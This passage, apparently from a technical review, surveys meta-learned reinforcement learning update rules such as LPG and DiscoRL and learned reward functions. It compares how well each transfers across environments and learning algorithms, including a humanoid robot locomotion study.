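In the first term, π̂ replaces the return in the ordinary policy gradient and determines how much more or less likely the agent's action becomes. The second term moves the agent's prediction y, a vector of 30 numbers, towards a target ŷ. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between y and ŷ, and c is a constant. A recurrent network with parameters η outputs π̂ and ŷ, and the outer loop trains this network by meta-gradient over many lifetimes.

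The researchers did not specify what y should predict. During training, y came to hold much the same information as a value function, and the rule used it for bootstrapping.

At each step, the rule's network receives the reward, the discount factor, a marker for the end of an episode, the probability of the chosen action, and the agent's predictions for the current and next states. Because it never receives the state itself or the identity of the action, the same rule can be used in a grid world with 9 or 18 actions and in an Atari game with screen images. Zheng and colleagues' reward function, by contrast, needs the state as input to recognise a key or a box.

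Oh and colleagues trained LPG on 15 toy environments, which were two kinds of grid world and simple chains with delayed rewards. It outperformed A2C on most of them. Agents trained with the finished rule exceeded human performance on 14 Atari games, although A2C was still better overall. Results on Atari improved as the number of toy environments grew, and the chains helped in particular.

Agents also differed in the learning rate they needed. A fixed rate that was too high for one environment and too low for another produced conflicting meta-gradients, so the program learned suitable settings for each environment during training. An engineer still had to choose the settings for a new environment by hand.

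Oh and colleagues extended this to larger environments with DiscoRL, the rule they published in *Nature* in 2025. They tested the Atari-trained version, Disco57, without changes on two unseen collections: ProcGen, which generates new game levels automatically, and DMLab-30, a set of first-person 3D tasks. They then produced Disco103 by adding both collections to the training set. They tested both versions on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, none of which had been used for training.

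They report that the rule performed well in unseen environments with very different observations and actions, and that it improved as the training environments became more numerous and varied. It also worked for agents with many more parameters and much more data than those used to discover it. Nobody has shown this kind of transfer between agents for a learned reward on a similar scale.

Learned rewards may not transfer as well as the update rule did in these results. An update rule can apply to many tasks because it contains little knowledge about any one of them. It cannot encode that boxes need keys, for example, so every new agent must learn this from its environment's rewards. A learned reward can supply such knowledge, but only for tasks where that knowledge remains true. It can also be used with an agent's existing learning algorithm, which an update rule would replace.

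Direct comparisons would help show which kind of knowledge is more useful to transfer. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) say the field severely lacked comparisons between methods before their work.

### Evidence beyond grid worlds

Recent research has applied learned rewards to much harder control problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Humanoid Robot Locomotion Control*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a meta-gradient to learn a reward alongside a walking policy. They trained the policy on 4,096 simulated copies of the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, checked it in a second simulator, and then ran it on the real robot without further training. This shows that the policy transferred from simulation to hardware, but not that the finished reward could train another policy.

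Lu and colleagues also tested their method on four MuJoCo tasks with two learning algorithms, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience. With both, agents learned faster and reached higher returns than with the tasks' original rewards or two other reward-learning methods. The method therefore works with more than one algorithm, but testing whether a learned reward transfers between algorithms would require freezing a reward learned with PPO and using it to train a new SAC agent. Similarly, any kind of agent can use the reward update in ExploRS, from *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, but each agent learns its own reward.

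A search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that froze a reward learned through policy training and then tested it with new actions or a different learning algorithm outside grid worlds. The 2024 robot-arm experiments come closest because they trained new agents on finished rewards, but every agent used PPO and controlled the same arm.
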